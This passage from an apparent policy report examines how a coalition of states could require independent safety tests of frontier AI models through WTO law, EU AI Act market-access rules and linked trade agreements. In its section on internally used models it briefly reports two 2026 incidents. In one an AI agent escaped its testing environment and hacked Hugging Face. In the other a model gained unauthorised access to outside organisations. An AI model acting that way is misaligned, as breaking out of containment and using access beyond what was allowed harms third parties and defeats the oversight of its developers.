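Someone also has to check the proof that non-members supply. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) compares Basel with CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. CITES lets parties accept permits from non-parties that are comparable to its own. Wildlife traders exploited this by routing animals through non-parties to make the trade look legal. The parties responded by accepting such permits only from states that had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for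 them. Basel has no equivalent check, which de Anzizu considers a weakness. A coalition that accepted AI safety tests from non-members would likewise need to know who had run them.

### What trade law allows for goods

The United States, China and most potential coalition members belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They have promised each other not to restrict trade in certain ways, and those promises still hold when some of them sign a new treaty among themselves.

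For goods, the main text is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires *most-favoured-nation treatment*, which means that any advantage a member gives to one country's product must go to the like product of every other member. Suppose Canada imports a chemical from a party to an environmental treaty but refuses the same chemical from a non-party. If both countries belong to the WTO, Canada has given one of them an advantage it denies the other. Article XI also forbids most outright bans on imports and exports. A ban on trade with non-parties will usually breach both articles, in which case it is lawful only if an exception applies.

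De Anzizu concludes that WTO rules do not prevent states from putting non-party restrictions in environmental treaties, as long as the restrictions mirror the rules among parties. That may well be right, but the Montreal Protocol is weak evidence for it. By the time of the OECD's study, nobody had formally challenged a trade restriction under such a treaty, and only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside the Protocol. An AI coalition without the United States or China would face a non-party with much larger grievances and enough trade lawyers to pursue them. The coalition also could not rely on its own treaty as a defence. In a 2006 case about genetically modified crops, a WTO panel declined to take account of a biosafety treaty because not every WTO member belonged to it.

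Article XX lists the general exceptions, which include measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A measure that fits one of these exceptions must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph, called the *chapeau*. The chapeau forbids governments from applying the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

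*US–Shrimp* is the leading case on how far this exception lets a country regulate what foreigners do abroad. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to have an escape hatch for sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from its panels, accepted that turtles were an exhaustible natural resource, and that a measure could still qualify for the exception even if it made market access depend on the exporting country's policies.

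The United States lost anyway, because of how it had applied the ban. It required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme, even if a different one would have protected turtles equally well. It turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat that caught it had used the required equipment. It had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and its certification procedure gave applicants no proper hearing.

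The United States kept the ban but changed how it worked. It accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness, let in properly caught shrimp from uncertified countries, and tried to negotiate an agreement with states around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised version and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement but did not have to succeed. The ruling helps a coalition of mid-sized states, which can offer talks to the United States and China but can't make either sign.

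GATT's security exception, Article XXI, is more permissive in some ways. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances that include war or another emergency in international relations. Some governments, including the United States, have argued that the member invoking the exception is the only judge of whether it applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019 in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, a case Ukraine brought after Russia restricted goods crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

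The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disagreements are not enough on their own. In an emergency, the government has wide discretion to define its security interests, but it must act in good faith and the measure must have some plausible connection to those interests. Russia won on the facts because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency by 2014.

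### Why AI mostly falls under the rules for services

Most AI companies sell access to a model over the internet, which is a service, so the relevant agreement is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). As *Between a rock and a hard place* explains, GATS applies the most-favoured-nation rule across the board but requires *national treatment* (treating foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones) only where a member has made a specific commitment. The same is true of *market access*, a promise not to impose certain limits, such as a quota on the number of suppliers.

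A lawyer assessing an AI rule must therefore read each coalition member's list of commitments. Many members agreed to open their markets for computer services in the 1990s, before frontier models existed, so it is debatable whether those commitments cover them. Chips and robots are goods, but WTO members have never settled whether purely digital products, such as downloadable model weights, are goods or services.

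Article XIV of GATS covers measures necessary to protect life or health or to maintain public order, and repeats GATT's chapeau almost word for word. GATT's exception for natural resources, which covered turtles, only required a measure to "relate to" its goal. GATS has no equivalent, so an AI coalition would have to meet the stricter standard of necessity. The GATS security exception, Article XIV *bis*, closely follows the one in GATT.

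### A coalition rule on untested models

Suppose Norway, Canada and 18 other states ratify a treaty on frontier models. Their own developers may not sell access to a frontier model until an accredited independent laboratory has tested it. Developers in non-party states may sell in the coalition's countries only if their models have passed the same test. A Californian company refuses the test, Norway blocks its sales, and the United States complains to the WTO. A cruder rule would bar every developer based in a non-party state, even if its models had passed the test.

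A rule that excludes models by origin breaches most-favoured-nation treatment almost by definition. If Britain belonged to the coalition, a British model could enter while an equally safe Californian one could not. WTO panels presume that two services are alike when a rule distinguishes between them only by origin. A rule that requires a testing certificate is much more likely to be lawful, because a Californian company with the certificate can sell on the same terms as a British one. It would still be open to challenge if the coalition recognised only laboratories on its own territory. GATS Article VII lets governments recognise certificates from particular countries, but they must give other countries a fair chance to show that their certificates deserve the same treatment.

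If Norway has promised market access for the service, a ban on all non-party developers looks like a quota of zero. In *US–Gambling* (2005), brought by Antigua and Barbuda, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on online betting as a zero quota. A testing requirement sets a quality standard and does not limit the number of suppliers, so Norway could argue that the market-access rule doesn't apply to it.

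National treatment may be a bigger problem for the testing rule than it first appears. If the treaty defined a frontier model by the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the rule would apply to everyone on paper but, on the July 2026 estimates, only to American and Chinese companies in practice. Under WTO law, a rule's effect on competition matters as well as its wording, so the United States could plausibly claim that Norway was protecting European developers. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, would be easier to defend, even if it covered the same companies at first.

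If Norway loses on any of these points, it needs an exception. It would probably argue that testing is necessary to protect life and health, and the United States would reply that experts disagree about whether frontier models endanger either. That disagreement would not necessarily defeat Norway's argument, because the Appellate Body held in *EC–Asbestos* (2001) that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies that reasoning to AI safety measures.

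Necessity also depends on whether Norway could have achieved its aim in a less restrictive way. The obvious alternative is to accept the developer's own test results. Norway can answer that an independent test is worth having because the developer has an interest in passing. It would find it harder to justify refusing an equally rigorous test by an American government laboratory. Its case would also be weaker if anyone in Norway could legally download a comparable untested model for free, because the restriction would then do less to reduce the danger.

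The two versions of the rule differ most under the chapeau. Turning away a tested Californian model because its home government has not joined would repeat the mistake in *US–Shrimp*, where the United States turned away shrimp from boats that had used the right equipment. The testing rule avoids this mistake if the coalition accepts tests of comparable quality, gives reasons for refusals, and has offered to negotiate with the United States and China. The coalition must also apply the rule at home. The United States lost the last stage of *US–Gambling* because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies that took online bets on horse races.

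A government that wanted to bar developers by nationality would probably have to justify the ban on security grounds. Norway would find it very hard to claim an emergency in its relations with the United States, a NATO ally, merely because Washington had declined to sign an AI treaty. It might have a stronger claim against a state that had used AI models to attack its power grid, but that would justify measures only against that state, not against all non-parties.

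The testing rule puts less pressure on outside governments to join than the Montreal Protocol did. The Protocol admitted an outsider's goods only if the outsider's government controlled the chemicals, whereas a rule that admits any tested model lets the Californian company comply by itself and removes much of its reason to lobby Washington to join. This seems acceptable for a coalition that mainly wants the testing done, but it may not be for one that needs inspections inside American data centres.

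### Who would decide the case in 2026

The United States would first ask for a panel. Norway could block the first request but not the second. If Norway lost, it could appeal, and the case would stop there because the Appellate Body has no members. The United States has blocked appointments for years, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Trade lawyers call such an appeal "appealing into the void", and it keeps the panel's ruling from taking effect. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, describes the system as in limbo and notes that the Biden administration did not reverse Trump's policy.

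On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States again refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), which describes the meeting, also mentions talks on reform, including the idea of making panel rulings final. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged that the wider reform talks had poor prospects of reaching agreement.

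Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. The European Union, Canada, Japan, Norway and China take part, but the United States does not. China could therefore pursue a complaint about Norway's testing rule to a final ruling. Norway could stall an American complaint indefinitely by filing an appeal that no one can hear, and the United States could do the same if Norway complained about American tariffs.

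A pending dispute may show how panels now treat rules about what happens in foreign factories. Russia has asked for a panel on the European Union's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for emissions from producing certain goods abroad. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU objected to the request and defended the charge as even-handed.

The United States has acted without waiting for WTO rulings. Brazil's request at the November meeting concerned extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, imposed after investigations under US trade law. A testing rule that could survive every stage of a WTO dispute might still draw similar tariffs.

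## When does access to a large market make foreign producers comply?

Even a lawful testing rule can fail, because a foreign company can refuse the test and leave the market. Its choice depends on how much the market is worth to it and how much trouble the rule causes. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford 2012), the best-known account of when companies stay, argues that the European Union can spread its rules abroad without international institutions or other states' cooperation.

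### The Brussels effect

The mechanism is commercial. Few global companies can afford to stop selling in the EU, so they adjust their products to its rules, and many then follow the same rules everywhere to avoid the cost of running several systems. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The jurisdiction has a large and fairly uniform consumer market.
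2. It has *regulatory capacity*, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to turn market size into influence.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rule's target cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave for a country with looser rules.
5. Production is *non-divisible*: companies do better with one version for the whole world than with a separate version for each market.

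Bradford thinks non-divisibility, where a company follows one standard across all its markets, explains most of the difference between rules that spread and rules that don't. Sometimes the reason for a single standard is legal. Two global companies cannot merge in America while staying separate in Europe, so a European refusal stops the merger everywhere. Sometimes a product is technically hard to separate by region, or separate versions cost too much to make. Some companies could split their products but keep one standard for the sake of their reputation.

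Bradford uses the term *de facto* Brussels effect for cases where companies voluntarily apply a rule worldwide. The *de jure* effect occurs when other governments copy the rule into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already follow it lobby them to do so.

A coalition could settle for foreign companies obeying its rule only when they sell in member countries. Its own consumers would still get the tested product, which is good enough for a rule about headlamps. This protects much less against an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the attacker could use an untested version outside the coalition.

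### Cars and ships

The Brussels effect starts with one very large regulator. Smaller states can try to assemble a comparable market by agreement, as they have done for cars. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, governments write common regulations for parts such as brakes and lights. A carmaker submits a sample to the authority in one member country. If it passes, every other party that applies the same regulation must accept the approval without testing again. The agreement has more than 50 parties, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not the United States or China.

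American law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. An American company that wants to sell in Germany still needs government approval there, whether or not the US government supports the system. One set of tests gives the company access to dozens of markets, and approval becomes more valuable as more countries join the system.

Foreign producers often comply only in the products they sell in the regulated market, though. The UN rules require amber rear indicators, while American rules also permit red ones, so some models have different lights in Europe and America. A company may also withdraw a product from the market. A newer UN regulation on cybersecurity requires carmakers to show that they manage security risks from design onwards. Porsche stopped selling its petrol-engined Macan in the EU in 2024 because the ageing model did not comply, but continued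 to sell it elsewhere. Porsche is German, so even access to a home market may not be worth the cost of updating an old product.

Complying in only one market is harder with ships, because the same ship can call at ports in many countries. The Paris Memorandum, in effect since 1982, coordinates port inspections by the maritime authorities of European coastal states and Canada. It is an administrative arrangement rather than a treaty, but it helps enforce binding conventions on safety and pollution, and EU law obliges EU members to carry out the inspections. The state where a ship is registered, known as its flag state, has the main duty to enforce those conventions on board, but some flag states do this badly. Inspectors therefore board ships under any flag, and they treat ships from states that have not joined a convention no more favourably than ships from states that have.

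The authorities choose which ships to inspect by risk, based on each ship's age, type and record. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, and a low-risk one is due every two or three years. Inspectors begin with the certificates, look further if something seems wrong, and can detain the ship until its owner fixes a serious fault. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from ports across the region. The authorities share their results, so an owner can't hide a bad record by switching from Hamburg to Rotterdam.

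Repairs made to pass inspection at one port stay with the ship when it sails to Houston or Shanghai. Inspectors can also examine the whole ship. A frontier AI model, however, runs in a data centre on another continent, and a regulator can examine little more than its answers unless the developer provides access.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing in force to a market-access condition for frontier models. It sets rules for AI systems and general-purpose models on the EU's internal market (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A Californian developer that sells there has the same duties as a French one.

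All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Nemko, a certification company. Providers whose models carry systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They are weaker than the independent test in the Norwegian example, because developers can largely evaluate their own models.

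A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list either.

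Refusing the code does not exempt Meta from the Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty signatories get. That certainty is limited because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, signatories can rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of it, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The code's detailed safety procedures therefore bind only the companies that agreed to them.

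The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

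A week before the enforcement powers began, the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk AI inside other products has until 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, but it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. The Commission could have used that power, which Schwab and colleagues mention, to extend the code to companies like Meta.

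### Do Bradford's conditions hold for frontier models?

The EU's market is large. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29 per cent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, compared with 49 per cent in the United States. That share is only a rough guide to Europe's value to an AI developer, because most of the revenue came from advertising and the region extends far beyond the EU. Regional figures for AI models alone are scarce.

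Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $40 billion, earns $8 billion of it in the EU, and keeps a quarter of its EU revenue as profit. Leaving the EU would cost it $2 billion a year, while the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. If the Commission could only levy that fine once a year, the developer would comply if compliance cost less than $1.2 billion, and otherwise ignore the rule and pay the fine. Because the Commission can also take the model off the market, the developer should be willing to spend up to $2 billion a year on compliance. A $100 million test would cost far less than either amount.

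Regulatory capacity is less certain. The AI Office has strong formal powers, but in November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Other mid-sized states have some capacity but lack the powers. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, including a very capable one in Britain, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

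The EU's record on political will is mixed. It kept its frontier rules on schedule but postponed the high-risk ones, and a large fine on an American company might still bring retaliation from Washington.

Most buyers meet the condition that the target of regulation cannot move. A hospital in Lyon can't relocate to Texas to use a better chatbot, although a multinational could shift some work to an office abroad. But the producers' laboratories and data centres are usually abroad already, so the EU has authority over little beyond the sale.

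Divisibility is the hardest condition to judge. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's (2026) argument that AI differs from data protection. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and handling data to meet the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to maintain a weaker system elsewhere. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the full risk reports only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues, however, that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will find it cheaper to adopt them worldwide than to customise models for each market.

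The two arguments mostly concern different duties. A developer can easily complete paperwork for one market and not for others. But once it has trained a model to refuse help with a chemical weapon, it has little reason to train a second one that helps. Filters that check each question and answer fall between these cases, and a developer could set them more strictly for European users than for others.

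Whether a company can split its service also depends on how a rule defines whom it covers. In June 2026, an American directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A developer can block users by location much more easily, so a coalition's rule is unlikely to make it suspend a model for everyone.

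### Late and missing products

If strict rules drive developers away, new models should reach Europe late or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tests this with 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, 68 cases in all. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as compute shortages or limited language support.

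Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. British and EU laws are broadly similar, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. GovAI attributes Britain's better record to this difference. Some of the delay may therefore come from uncertainty, which a clear common test could reduce.

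The delays rarely kept the most capable model of the day out of Europe. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web application arrived 71 days late in the EU, although software developers there could use the model from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

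GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays, but its data end before enforcement began, so they cannot show how developers will react to a fine or an order to change a model.

In other launches, companies have withheld part of a product. OpenAI's video generator Sora appeared in the United States in December 2024 and in Europe about two months later, according to Euronews (2025). In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year, though European users would get it on Macs. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law which Apple says would force it to give rival assistants deep access to users' devices. Apple says it offered to introduce a safer form of access over 18 months and that the Commission refused.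 Apple kept selling the phones even though the dispute concerns opening its products to competitors, a much more expensive demand than a safety test.

### Have other governments copied the rules?

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether governments have copied the EU. They selected the EU and 19 states, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they collected and coded original laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, looking for provisions in four areas:

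- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

If a complete search of a country's documents found nothing in an area, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

The study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of the four areas, but only the EU has binding, economy-wide AI law in all of them. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, just six are in binding law. Two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Framework Act. (The study's abstract omits the Korean duty, stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one.) Ninety of the 136 provisions include self-assessment,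 and 30 allow for an independent assessor.

Governments have copied the EU's category of high-risk uses more readily than its category of general-purpose models, which no other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted by name. South Korea comes closest, with its own compute threshold and a power to designate models. Chile's government based a bill closely on the AI Act, but academics, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings. Two Chilean experts did not expect the bill to advance in its present form. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also have bills that would place duties on AI providers, but none had passed by the end of July.

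Some of the EU's lead comes from the method, since Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from EU law. They also recorded what the documents require, not what companies do. Still, the *de jure* effect looks weak for frontier models, and a coalition could not simply recognise its members' existing tests, because most provisions name a kind of test without stating what counts as passing. The 1958 vehicle agreement works because an approval means the same thing in Japan as in Germany, and an AI coalition would have to set its own common pass mark to achieve this.

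### Who needs whom?

A large market can make foreign producers comply only if its buyers can credibly do without the product. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for mid-sized states, argues that these states can't do without foreign AI. He expects companies with inferior AI to lose to foreign rivals, and governments without good models to struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges. He says countries also need models as good as their attackers'. Mid-sized states lack the capital, energy and chips to build such models, so he advises them to secure reliable imports.

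*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that no other country has a model in the top fifty. After the American directive of June 2026, Washington exempted some trusted partners. A producer's government could use such exemptions to reward states that stay out of a coalition.

Leaving Europe may also cost a developer less than it earns there, because it can use the freed chips to serve other customers. If the company that makes $2 billion a year in profit in the EU already has plenty of spare chips, leaving costs it the full $2 billion. But if chips are scarce and it can recover 96 per cent of that profit by serving customers elsewhere, leaving costs only $80 million, and it would rather leave than pay for a $100 million test.

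Leicht therefore doubts that importers can control how developers build their models. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that domestic regulation by mid-sized states never constrained frontier development much and is now counterproductive, so these states should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

Mid-sized states are much stronger buyers together. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others combine their purchasing power through binding, reciprocal public procurement commitments. The proposal is mainly meant to give alternative suppliers dependable customers, but governments could attach a safety test to the same contracts. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI already sets testing requirements for suppliers to the government, although it does not bind anyone else.

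Pooling markets also makes it harder for a developer to find other buyers for the capacity of its scarce chips. A developer that leaves Norway can easily sell that capacity elsewhere. If the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and Brazil all set the same condition, a developer that left them all would have far fewer potential customers and would probably have to lower its prices to attract them. Competition also encourages compliance, because a developer that leaves loses its customers to any rival willing to take the test.

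Leicht's own argument is consistent with this. He recommends joint negotiations, and he expects that a complete cut-off would badly damage both the exporting country's credibility and its companies' finances. A developer has good reason to accept a modest test rather than risk a cut-off.

The evidence so far supports the coalition's case when its demands place little burden on developers. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, and by 2026 the four in GovAI's study were releasing their public models in Europe on time. The evidence is much less informative about heavier burdens, such as holding back a finished model for six months. Nordhaus's climate tariff also became less effective as the rule became stricter.

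### Models that stay inside the company

A market-access condition does not affect a model that its developer never sells. A company could use its strongest model internally to write software or design the next model, and sell only a weaker one that has passed the test. The AI Act largely allows this. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the legal text), its duties also should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

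Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission demanded information from both companies because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient in its view, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Euronews also asks whether the Act applies to models that escape during tests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

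By late November, the Commission had asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their security practices. If it can require answers about models that are not on sale, the exemption may be narrower than the lawyers think.

The UN's cybersecurity regulation makes approval of a car depend partly on how its manufacturer manages risk. A coalition could write a similar condition from the start, refusing to admit any of a developer's models unless the developer followed set security rules for all of them, including those it kept for itself. The developer could then lose sales over its handling of a model it never meant to sell. Checking compliance would be difficult because inspectors would need the developer's consent to enter a laboratory in California. Meeting the condition would also cost more than testing one finished product.

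### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models also create leakage, because people in the coalition's countries can download weights published abroad. The AI Act covers models supplied free of charge, and its open-source exemptions do not extend to models with systemic risk. But the developer may have no European sales to lose, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU.

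Open models are now close to the best. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that they match closed models on several kinds of commercially valuable work for much less money. Leicht rates them lower, generally one generation behind the frontier.

People also use Chinese open-weight models heavily. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that these models drew about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models. American models drew 33 per cent. OpenRouter's users are not typical of all AI customers, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that some American companies have also moved work to Chinese models to save money.

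Cheap alternatives give a coalition more bargaining power over closed developers, because its companies could switch to them if an American supplier left. They also weaken the rule, because the alternative may be a model that nobody has tested. If testing delays a closed model for longer than open-weight developers need to catch up, people in the coalition can download an equally capable untested model before the tested one goes on sale.

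A coalition could still forbid cloud providers on its territory to host untested weights, and forbid banks, hospitals and government departments there to use them. Most large organisations would probably obey, since they have much to lose and regulators already inspect them. But the ban would not stop a criminal who rents a few servers abroad, and criminal misuse is one of the main dangers the test is supposed to reduce.

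## How do linked agreements make a rule costly to break?

A testing rule for AI models depends on the governments that adopt it as well as the companies that must obey it. A coalition member might stop enforcing the test because its hospitals want a model that hasn't passed, or because a developer offers to build a data centre there. Its partners can discourage this by tying the rule to something else the government values, usually trade. Scholars of international relations call this *issue linkage*.

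Suppose Canada would gain 2 by admitting untested models. If the testing treaty stands alone, Canada breaks it. Now suppose the same partners also give Canada trade benefits worth 3 and would withdraw them if it broke the rule. Breaking the rule would then gain Canada 2 but lose it 3, a net loss of 1, so it keeps testing.

Linkage can also give a state a reason to join. If the test costs Chile 2 and membership brings new trade benefits worth 3, Chile gains 1 by joining. But if Chile already has those benefits under an older agreement, linking them to the test adds no new benefit and puts the existing ones at risk.

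The link fails if a country gains more from breaking the rule than it loses in benefits. If admitting untested models is worth 4 to Canada and the lost benefits are worth 3, Canada still gains 1 by breaking the rule. Its partners lose the testing and, if they carry out the threat, also lose some of their trade with Canada.

Linkage also fails if Canada doubts that its partners will impose the penalty. If it thinks they will with probability *p*, its expected loss from breaking the rule is 3*p*, so it keeps the rule only if *p* is above two-thirds. Canada has reason for doubt, because imposing the penalty also hurts the partner that does it, and each would rather leave it to the others.

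Delay weakens the threat further. Suppose Canada gains 2 a year from breaking the rule, and its partners take three years to win a case and withdraw benefits worth 3 a year. Over six years, Canada gains 12 and loses 9. WTO penalties generally don't cover past harm, so a government that admitted an untested model for a year and then stopped might face no penalty.

### What happened when states used the link

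After Antigua and Barbuda won *US–Gambling*, the United States did not fully comply. In 2007, arbitrators decided that Antigua could respond by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, though it had asked for $3.4 billion. Antigua received formal authorisation in 2013 but did not use it in the decade that followed. Despite winning the case, the small state had no penalty large enough to change American policy. Other WTO members could not add to the penalty, because only a state that brings a case and wins may retaliate.

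In 2017, the United States lost a case against Guatemala over a linked labour rule. Their trade agreement, which included other Central American countries, obliged each party to enforce its labour laws. The panel agreed that Guatemala had neglected enforcement at several workplaces, but the agreement covered only failures that affected trade, and the United States had not proved enough of an effect.

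An AI rule with the same wording would be hard to enforce. A government that waives a safety test may endanger its neighbours without changing the price of anything they sell. A country that wins a complaint can usually withdraw only benefits equal to its own trade losses. If Canada's breach made a cyberattack on Norway more likely but cost Norwegian companies 0.1 in sales, Norway could withdraw about 0.1 in benefits, and Canada would still gain 1.9 from the breach. A coalition would have to write a different formula into its treaty, such as a fixed penalty for each untested model.

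### AI clauses in trade and digital agreements

The most direct legal form of linkage is a technology chapter inside a trade agreement. Chapter 14 of the CPTPP, the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, covers data flows, privacy, consumer protection and access to source code, and a party that breaks a trade commitment can ultimately lose tariff cuts. However, the chapter predates generative AI and has no dedicated rules for governing it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*. Its source-code article also restricts governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of sale, so a test that required inspectors to read a developer's code would need an exception.

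Only 2.5 per cent of trade agreements worldwide mention AI, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025). It counts 14 such agreements in the Asia-Pacific region, nine of which have provisions specifically about AI. Khorana and Mahate study a broader set of AI-relevant rules in 16 agreements involving 50 countries, but their five categories all concern data, such as privacy and where companies must keep their servers, and none covers safety testing.

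The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, has an AI article. Its parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI, according to the wording in Law Insider's *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts*. The original treaty provides for mediation and arbitration, but an annex excludes four articles from both, including those on data flows and the location of servers. The AI article is not among the four, so one party could in principle take another to arbitration over it.

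A government that brought a complaint under the AI clause of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) would struggle to win, because the clause only requires members to try. In 2021, a panel considered a comparable promise in the trade agreement between the European Union and South Korea. South Korea had promised to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify core labour conventions, but after nearly a decade it had still not ratified several of them. The panel thought progress had been slow but found no breach of that promise. A government could probably meet DEPA's AI clause by publishing voluntary guidelines.

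DEPA is not part of any tariff agreement, so partners have little to withdraw if a member breaks a rule. Other digital agreements have a stronger link because they amend an existing trade treaty. The UK Government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) replaces the electronic-commerce section of the two countries' free trade agreement. The version of the Korea–Singapore agreement published by KITA, South Korea's trade association, replaces a whole chapter of an existing treaty. The Singapore–Australia agreement also builds on an older trade treaty, and it has binding rules on data flows but treats AI as a subject for cooperation.

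The newest of these agreements is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed on 14 November 2026. It is legally binding and will enter into force 180 days after signature, according to Cepeda's *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). Members that are ready can start particular projects first, and others can join later. In *Preparing for DEFA* (2026), which draws on a preliminary text, CEIAS expected Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and perhaps Vietnam to seek longer deadlines for some duties.

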